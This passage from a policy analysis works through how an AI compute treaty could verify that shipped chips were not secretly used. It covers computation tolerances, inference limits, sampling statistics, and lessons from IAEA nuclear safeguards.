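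A discovered violation can help end an arms control agreement, though not necessarily at once, and agreements also fail for other reasons. The United States withdrew from a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, but the treaty had lasted more than 30 years. Alexander mentions New START, a US-Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

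The agreement's collapse might do more harm than the hidden computation itself. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets total computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, developers could use those chips to advance much faster than they could have before the pause. The draft agreement would let its Executive Council limit chip production partly to avoid such a build-up.

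But the danger of collapse doesn't justify a tolerance of zero. Honest carriers lose records, and installers run undeclared tests. If every such incident counted as a violation, the parties would constantly accuse one another over chips that had done nothing important. With an agreed tolerance, they could correct small anomalies and keep the formal dispute process for larger ones.

The case for closing large gaps is stronger than the case for ignoring transit, especially under an agreement with thresholds as low as the draft's. Verifiers could close these gaps without accounting for every chip-hour. Tolerating about 10^23 FLOP of hidden training computation per party each year would be a reasonable starting point.

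### A limit for inference

That budget might not be strict enough for a host that ran existing models. At best, a verifier can find out whether chips in transit ran and for how long, so an inference limit would have to be set in chip-days, regardless of what the chips were doing.

Negotiators could begin with the amount of work they are willing to let hidden agents do. At the published speed for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 460 B200 chips can run 1,100 agents at 50 tokens a second. One B200 therefore provides about 57 agent-hours a day. If the limit were 10,000 agent-hours in a fortnight, as many hours as five people work in a year, it would convert as follows:

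- 10,000 agent-hours ÷ 57 = about 175 B200 chip-days
- 175 × 2.5 H100-equivalents per B200 = about 440 chip-days

In training, 440 chip-days would yield 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, so this limit would be stricter than a training tolerance of 10^23 FLOP. A much lower limit would achieve little, because the draft would let anyone keep six B200s, which could provide almost 5,000 agent-hours in a fortnight if they ran the model as efficiently.

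The right number of agent-hours depends on the model. For public models that can do little harm, the training tolerance may be enough. If a state's developers have models that can do much of the work of AI research, the parties would need a separate limit like the one above, based on the strongest model the state could obtain. If a model could cause a catastrophe within hours on a few chips, no useful limit on transfers would be low enough. The parties would have to secure the model itself and reconsider whether anyone should keep 16 chips unmonitored.

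An inference limit should also account for memory, since chips with the same arithmetic speed, such as the H100 and H200, can serve very different numbers of agents. The draft already counts memory capacity when it defines a cluster, and it lets the Technical Body restrict memory speed in monitored facilities. A register of chips in transit could record both memory capacity and memory speed.

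## How precise a proof of non-operation must be

A proof of non-operation is evidence that chips did not run during a window, or ran for less than a stated amount. Its resolution is the smallest amount of operation it can distinguish from none. The tolerance and the number of chips determine the resolution a verifier needs. How hard that resolution is to achieve depends on the kind of errors in the evidence and how many of the chips the host ran.

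### Allowed hours per chip

Once negotiators have chosen a tolerance, one division gives the average time that each chip may run:

allowed hours per chip = tolerance in chip-hours ÷ number of chips

At 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilization, an H100 performs 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 10^23 FLOP takes about 28,070 chip-hours. For a shipment of 10,000 chips, that is 2.8 hours per chip. In the last three rows of the table, 100 equal shipments share one tolerance, as they might under an annual budget.

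| Chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 100 shipments of 1,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 100 shipments of 10,000 | 10 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 100 shipments of 100,000 | 1 second | 10 seconds | 1.7 minutes |

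The formula doesn't include the length of the window, so ten thousand chips may run for 2.8 hours each whether they are away for three days or three months. Those 2.8 hours are 4 per cent of a three-day delivery, 0.8 per cent of 14 days and 0.13 per cent of 90 days in storage.

Sharing an annual tolerance among 100 shipments divides every figure by 100. With a total tolerance of 10^23 FLOP and 10,000 chips in each shipment, each chip may run for 1.7 minutes, which is probably less time than its server takes to start. A verifier is unlikely to measure use that precisely on every shipment, so under an annual tolerance it would have to rely more on evidence that the chips could not run at all.

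The table's figures are also for H100s at 50 per cent utilization. Baker and colleagues report that utilization ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the workload and the hardware. The 2.8 hours would fall to 1.6 hours at 90 per cent utilization, or to 19 minutes with Rubin chips at 50 per cent. A verifier that knows only how long the chips ran should assume the most efficient use realistic for that chip model.

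Baker and colleagues warn that small violations may also be hard to distinguish from statistical noise, and their methods aim to detect much larger ones. Two thousand chips running for two months would use 2.9 million chip-hours, or about 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly 100 times the tolerance of 10^23 FLOP.

### How a power limit relaxes the requirement

A verifier can accept coarser evidence about the chips if it knows how much electricity the host had. With 1 MW, a host can run about 770 H100s at once, which would take 36 hours to perform 10^23 FLOP. In theory, the host could rotate through all 10,000 chips and run each for only 2.8 hours, but it would have to install and remove 13 batches of servers within the 14 days. In practice, the verifier needs evidence that would reveal 36 hours of use on several hundred chips.

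If the power supply is small enough, the verifier needs no evidence of how long the chips ran. Reaching 10^23 FLOP takes about 36 MWh, so a host supplying an average of 109 kW would need the full 14 days. The limit is 11 kW (about enough for one server) for 10^22 FLOP and 1.1 MW for 10^24 FLOP. Rubin chips would need only 24 kW to reach 10^23 FLOP in 14 days.

These limits need a safety margin. They assume that each H100 draws 1.3 kW, but researchers have measured 0.97 kW in real training, which would lower a limit of 109 kW to 81 kW. Baker and colleagues also point out that a chip's power use is not proportional to its clock speed, and a chip running below full speed often does more computation per kilowatt-hour. A host with 1 MW and more than 9,000 idle chips could therefore get more computation from the same power by running more of them at a lower speed. The verifier should base its limit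 on the chip's most efficient speed.

### Ideas from nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with a similar problem for decades. It checks that countries with civil nuclear programmes don't divert uranium or plutonium to weapons, although nobody can account for every gram. Its safeguards glossary defines the quantities it uses to decide how much precision is enough.

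A **significant quantity** is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The tolerance serves the same purpose for computation. The nuclear figures are disputed. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that both should be about eight times lower. Any number of FLOP that negotiators choose is likely to be disputed too.

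**Timeliness** concerns how soon inspectors detect a diversion. The IAEA starts from the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into metal parts for a weapon. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Cochran quotes detection goals of one month for unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium and one year for low-enriched uranium. Cochran finds the one-month goal puzzling because it is longer than the conversion time for metal, and considers both periods too short for diplomacy to stop the weapon.

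Computation leaves even less time to respond. A secretly trained model can be used as soon as the run ends, and confiscating the chips doesn't delete copies of it. A check at delivery can therefore deter a single run or interrupt a series, but it can't undo a finished run. If a host needed three shipments to exceed the Strict Threshold, a reliable check after each delivery would reveal the violation in time. The IAEA tells states twice a year whether recorded shipments match recorded receipts, which would be much too slow for this purpose.

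**Detection probability** is the chance that inspectors identify a diversion of a given size, and **false alarm probability** is the chance that their data indicate a diversion when none has occurred. The glossary lists detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 per cent for low, medium and high levels of verification, and a typical false alarm probability of 1 per cent. According to Cochran, a panel of advisers proposed the first numbers for such goals in 1977, and the agency accepted them as planning guidelines, not requirements. The agency's limited resources and resistance from member countries have kept inspections less frequent than the goals imply.

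**Material unaccounted for** is the difference between what the records say should be present and what a physical inventory finds:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

In a store of separate, identifiable items, the difference between the records and a count of the stock should be zero. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, measurement errors almost always leave a difference. Chips can be counted, but their running time has to be measured, as a powder does. The equivalent difference for a shipment is the running hours recorded at arrival, minus the hours recorded at departure, minus the hours used in any declared tests.

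A plant can lose a significant quantity of plutonium within its ordinary measurement error. Cochran puts the unexplained difference at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, at 0.5 to 1 per cent of throughput. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 800 kg of plutonium, would have a difference of 4 to 8 kg, or up to one significant quantity. A plant ten times as large with the same percentage difference would have up to ten significant quantities, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't depend on the size of the plant.

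Large chip shipments have the same problem. Over 14 days, 10,000 chips could run for 3.36 million chip-hours, and the tolerance of 28,070 chip-hours is 0.84 per cent of that. But the verifier has an advantage over a nuclear inspector, because an honest shipment's true total is zero, and distinguishing a small amount from zero is usually easier than weighing tonnes of material to within 1 per cent.

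Precise accounting can't find what nobody has declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recounts that earlier IAEA inspections focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose the verifier estimates the total hours that a shipment ran, and the errors in that estimate follow a bell curve. The standard error is the typical size of those errors. If the verifier raises an alarm whenever the estimate exceeds 1.64 standard errors, 5 per cent of shipments that never ran will trigger false alarms. For the estimate to exceed that level 95 per cent of the time, the true total must be another 1.64 standard errors higher. The smallest total that the verifier can reliably detect is therefore about 3.3 standard errors.

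With the IAEA's example targets of 1 per cent false alarms and 90 per cent detection, the tolerance must be at least 3.6 standard errors instead of 3.3, so the choice between these targets makes little difference. At 3.3, a tolerance of 28,070 chip-hours requires a standard error of no more than about 8,500 chip-hours for the whole shipment. How accurately the verifier must measure each chip depends on how the individual errors combine.

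Random errors differ from chip to chip and partly cancel out, so when the verifier adds up readings from N chips, the error in the total grows only with the square root of N. For 10,000 chips, the error in the total is 100 times the error on one chip. The verifier could therefore detect an average of 2.8 hours of use per chip even if each reading were wrong by about 85 hours (3.5 days), although one such reading would reveal almost nothing about its chip.

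A shared error shifts every chip's reading in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel out. If all the readings are 2.8 hours too low, the host can run every chip for 2.8 hours and the shipment will appear unused. Any shared bias must therefore stay below 2.8 hours. If the verifier knows only the bias's typical size and not its maximum, the rule of 3.3 standard errors means that the typical size must stay below about 51 minutes.

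| Largest acceptable error per chip at 10^23 FLOP | One shipment of 10,000 | 100 such shipments sharing the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.5 days | 8.5 hours |
| Shared | 2.8 hours | 1.7 minutes |

With 100 times as many chips, the limit on shared error becomes 100 times stricter, but the limit on random error becomes only ten times stricter because there are more readings to average.

Shared errors are likely in practice, because the chips may come from one production batch, travel at the same temperature and be measured by the same instrument at the end. A cheating host can also exploit shared errors, because they are predictable. A host that has studied the bias can choose a running time just short of what the evidence would reveal, and do so again with the next shipment. It can't do this with random error, because nobody knows in advance which chips will have low readings, and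 a chip that the host has used may just as easily have a high one. Ordinary statistics assume that errors are unrelated to anyone's intentions, which isn't a safe assumption here.

According to the IAEA's glossary, repeating a measurement reduces random error but leaves systematic error unchanged. Inspectors estimate systematic error by measuring standards with known values. For chips, the standards could be chips of the same model that the verifier has kept in its custody and run for a known time.

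Reference chips can determine the bias accurately enough only if the random error in each reading is already fairly small. About 100 chips would be enough if that error is 8.5 hours, but even 10,000 would be too few if it is 85 hours. The 3.5-day limit is therefore more a theoretical maximum than a sensible target.

Measuring each chip at both ends of the journey also helps, because any constant bias cancels when one measurement is subtracted from the other. The IAEA similarly compares the amount of nuclear material a shipper states with the amount the receiver measures. It also adds up these differences over time, which can expose repeated losses that are each too small to detect in a single comparison.

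### A few chips for 14 days, or all of them for three hours

Inspectors may not want to examine all 10,000 chips. How many they need to check depends on how the host divided its 28,070 chip-hours. The fewest chips it could use is 84, running for all 14 days. The IAEA's formula for the size of a random sample is:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of chips, D is the number that the host has used, and β is the acceptable chance that inspectors pick none of the used ones. With N = 10,000, D = 84 and β = 0.05, inspectors need to check 351 chips. The table applies the formula to other ways of performing 10^23 FLOP, except where every chip has run. Inspectors then need to check only one.

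| Chips the host ran | Time on each | Chips to check for 95 per cent detection |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 14 days | 351 |
| 147 | 8 days | 202 |
| 770 | 36 hours | 39 |
| 2,000 | 14 hours | 15 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 1 |

As the host spreads the work over more chips, inspectors can check fewer of them but need a finer measurement. A very crude test would identify a chip that had run for two weeks. If the host ran every chip for 2.8 hours, inspectors could check any chip, but they would need a test precise enough to detect 2.8 hours of use.

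Nuclear inspectors face the same range of possibilities. The IAEA distinguishes between gross defects, where most of the material in an item is missing, partial defects, and bias defects, where only a small fraction is missing. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gives uncertainties of 1 to 10 per cent for the instruments used to find partial defects. Finding bias defects requires laboratory analysis, which is accurate to between 0.1 and 1 per cent. The 2.8 hours are 0.84 per cent of a 14-day window, so detecting them would require accuracy in the range of that laboratory analysis.

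The IAEA often combines many cheap checks with a few precise ones, and a verifier could do the same with chips:

- Check 351 chips with a test that reveals 36 hours of use or more.
- Check 39 chips with a test that reveals 2.8 hours or more.

If the host ran each chip for more than 36 hours, the larger sample would probably include one of them. If it ran each for less time, it would have needed at least 770 chips to reach 10^23 FLOP, so the smaller sample would probably include one. A host that mixed long and short runs would face about the same overall risk.

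These numbers assume that a test detects every chip that has run for long enough. If the coarse test detected only half of the chips that had run for 14 days, inspectors would need to check about 700 chips instead of 351.

Inspectors would also have to spread the sample across the shipment, because 84 chips fill only 11 eight-chip servers. If they opened 44 servers and tested all 352 chips, they would have just a 33 per cent chance of finding one that the host had used. Testing one chip in each of 299 servers would raise the chance to 95 per cent. Sixteen Vera Rubin racks match the 8-bit speed of the whole example shipment, so inspectors could check every rack and would have little reason to sample.

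Inspectors need a much larger sample when chips are stored for a long time, because the host can reach the tolerance by running fewer chips. In a three-day delivery, the host would have to run 390 chips, and inspectors would need to check 77. In 90 days of storage, the host would need to run only 13, and inspectors would have to check 2,059.

### Seals, hours records and outside evidence

The table compares four kinds of evidence for 10,000 H100s, a 14-day window and a tolerance of 10^23 FLOP.

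| Evidence | What the verifier must be able to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intact seals | No more than 83 chips were in containers with broken or missing seals | A broken seal doesn't reveal how long the chips ran |
| Hours record | Chips ran for less than 2.8 hours on average | A shared bias or a false record |
| Limited power supply | The host had less than 109 kW on average | Covers only known locations |
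| Servers shipped separately | The host had fewer than 11 matching eight-chip servers | The host may own spare servers |

A seal gives yes-or-no evidence. The IAEA's glossary uses it as an example of an "attributes test", in which an item either has a certain property or doesn't. If a seal is intact and the chips inside had no power, they ran for zero hours, and the verifier has nothing to measure. (A seal on a container with its own power and cooling proves much less, because the chips could run without leaving it.)

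If a seal is broken, the verifier has to assume that the chips behind it could have run for the entire window. Suppose that each of the shipment's 1,250 servers has its own seal and that rough handling damages 1 per cent of the seals. About 100 chips could then have run for a total of 33,600 chip-hours, which is more than the tolerance. One broken seal on a container with 100 chips would have the same effect.

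Even so, the intact seals help a lot, because with only 100 chips in doubt, the allowed time per chip rises from 2.8 hours to 281 hours (11.7 days). An hours record far too coarse for the whole shipment would be good enough for those 100 chips. Seals and hours records are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

A record of operating hours can show how long a chip ran, not only whether it ran. An electronic counter could easily record seconds, which is more than precise enough, so the main concern would be whether someone had altered or reset it. Physical traces of use might be harder to falsify, but estimates based on them would probably have larger errors, some of them shared across chips. Neither kind of record necessarily shows how fast the chips were working, so the verifier would still have to assume a utilization.

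Evidence about the power supply can be very coarse, because running the whole shipment takes 13 MW, about 120 times the limit of 109 kW. One finding about a building also covers every chip inside it. But the verifier needs to know everywhere the chips went. The chips could also run on diesel generators instead of the grid, and about 10,000 litres of fuel would be enough to reach 10^23 FLOP.

### Shipping servers separately

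One safeguard that requires no measurement of the chips is to have one carrier take the eight-chip boards and another bring the servers only after the boards have reached a monitored site. Neither carrier then has a working system, and an ordinary haulier or warehouse company would probably have no way to run the boards.

A prepared host needs only 11 matching servers to reach 10^23 FLOP in 14 days, or 19 in eight days. A state could easily keep that many in storage, and inspectors would struggle to prove that it didn't. Separate shipment would do more to prevent a run of 10^24 FLOP, which takes 105 servers over 14 days or 183 over eight.

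Registering servers as well as chips would make it harder to keep spares. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines AI hardware broadly enough to include power supplies and networking equipment, so an annex could extend the register to servers. Because there are many ordinary servers, the register would have to cover only the models that accept these boards.

Separate shipment would also require owners to assemble and test the systems after delivery, and the extra handling would make damage more likely. These drawbacks would be greater for integrated racks, which leave the factory already assembled. For racks, evidence about power and cooling along the route is probably more practical.

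### Legitimate tests and false alarms

A day-long burn-in test of 10,000 chips uses 240,000 chip-hours, or 8.5 times the tolerance. The test makes verification harder even if the installer declares it. If the verifier knew the length of a 24-hour test only to within 10 per cent, the shared error of 2.4 hours on every chip would use up most of the 2.8 hours allowed. A host could also do useful training during a declared test unless somebody checked what the chips were running.

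The simplest solution is to run long tests at monitored sites, before the window opens or after it closes. Short checks are less of a problem, since switching on all 10,000 chips for 10 minutes uses 1,667 chip-hours, or 6 per cent of the tolerance for one shipment. But if 100 shipments shared that tolerance, the same check on each would together use almost six times the allowed amount, so an annual budget should not count short tests that the owner has declared and the verifier has confirmed.

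The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of chips tested. If a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of unused chips, testing 351 chips from an honest shipment will produce at least one false alarm 97 per cent of the time. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would require a test that wrongly flags only one unused chip in 7,000. Alternatively, inspectors could use a better method to re-examine any chip that tests positive.

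Even with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per shipment, a country with 100 honest shipments a year would face about five false alarms annually. Suppose a second, independent test, also with 5 per cent false alarms and 95 per cent detection, followed each alarm. Only 0.25 per cent of honest shipments would fail both tests, or about one every four years. The chance of detecting a real violation would fall from 95 to 90 per cent, which seems acceptable. The second test would have to use a different method, because a bias common to both could cause the same false alarm twice or hide the same violation.

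Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous findings could first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of some chips. For a shipment, a closer investigation could mean measuring every chip instead of a sample. They also suggest partial penalties, to deter a party from building up a large violation out of many ambiguous ones. An alarm that inspectors can neither confirm nor explain should therefore stay on the record and count towards the party's budget, even if it is too weak to justify an accusation.
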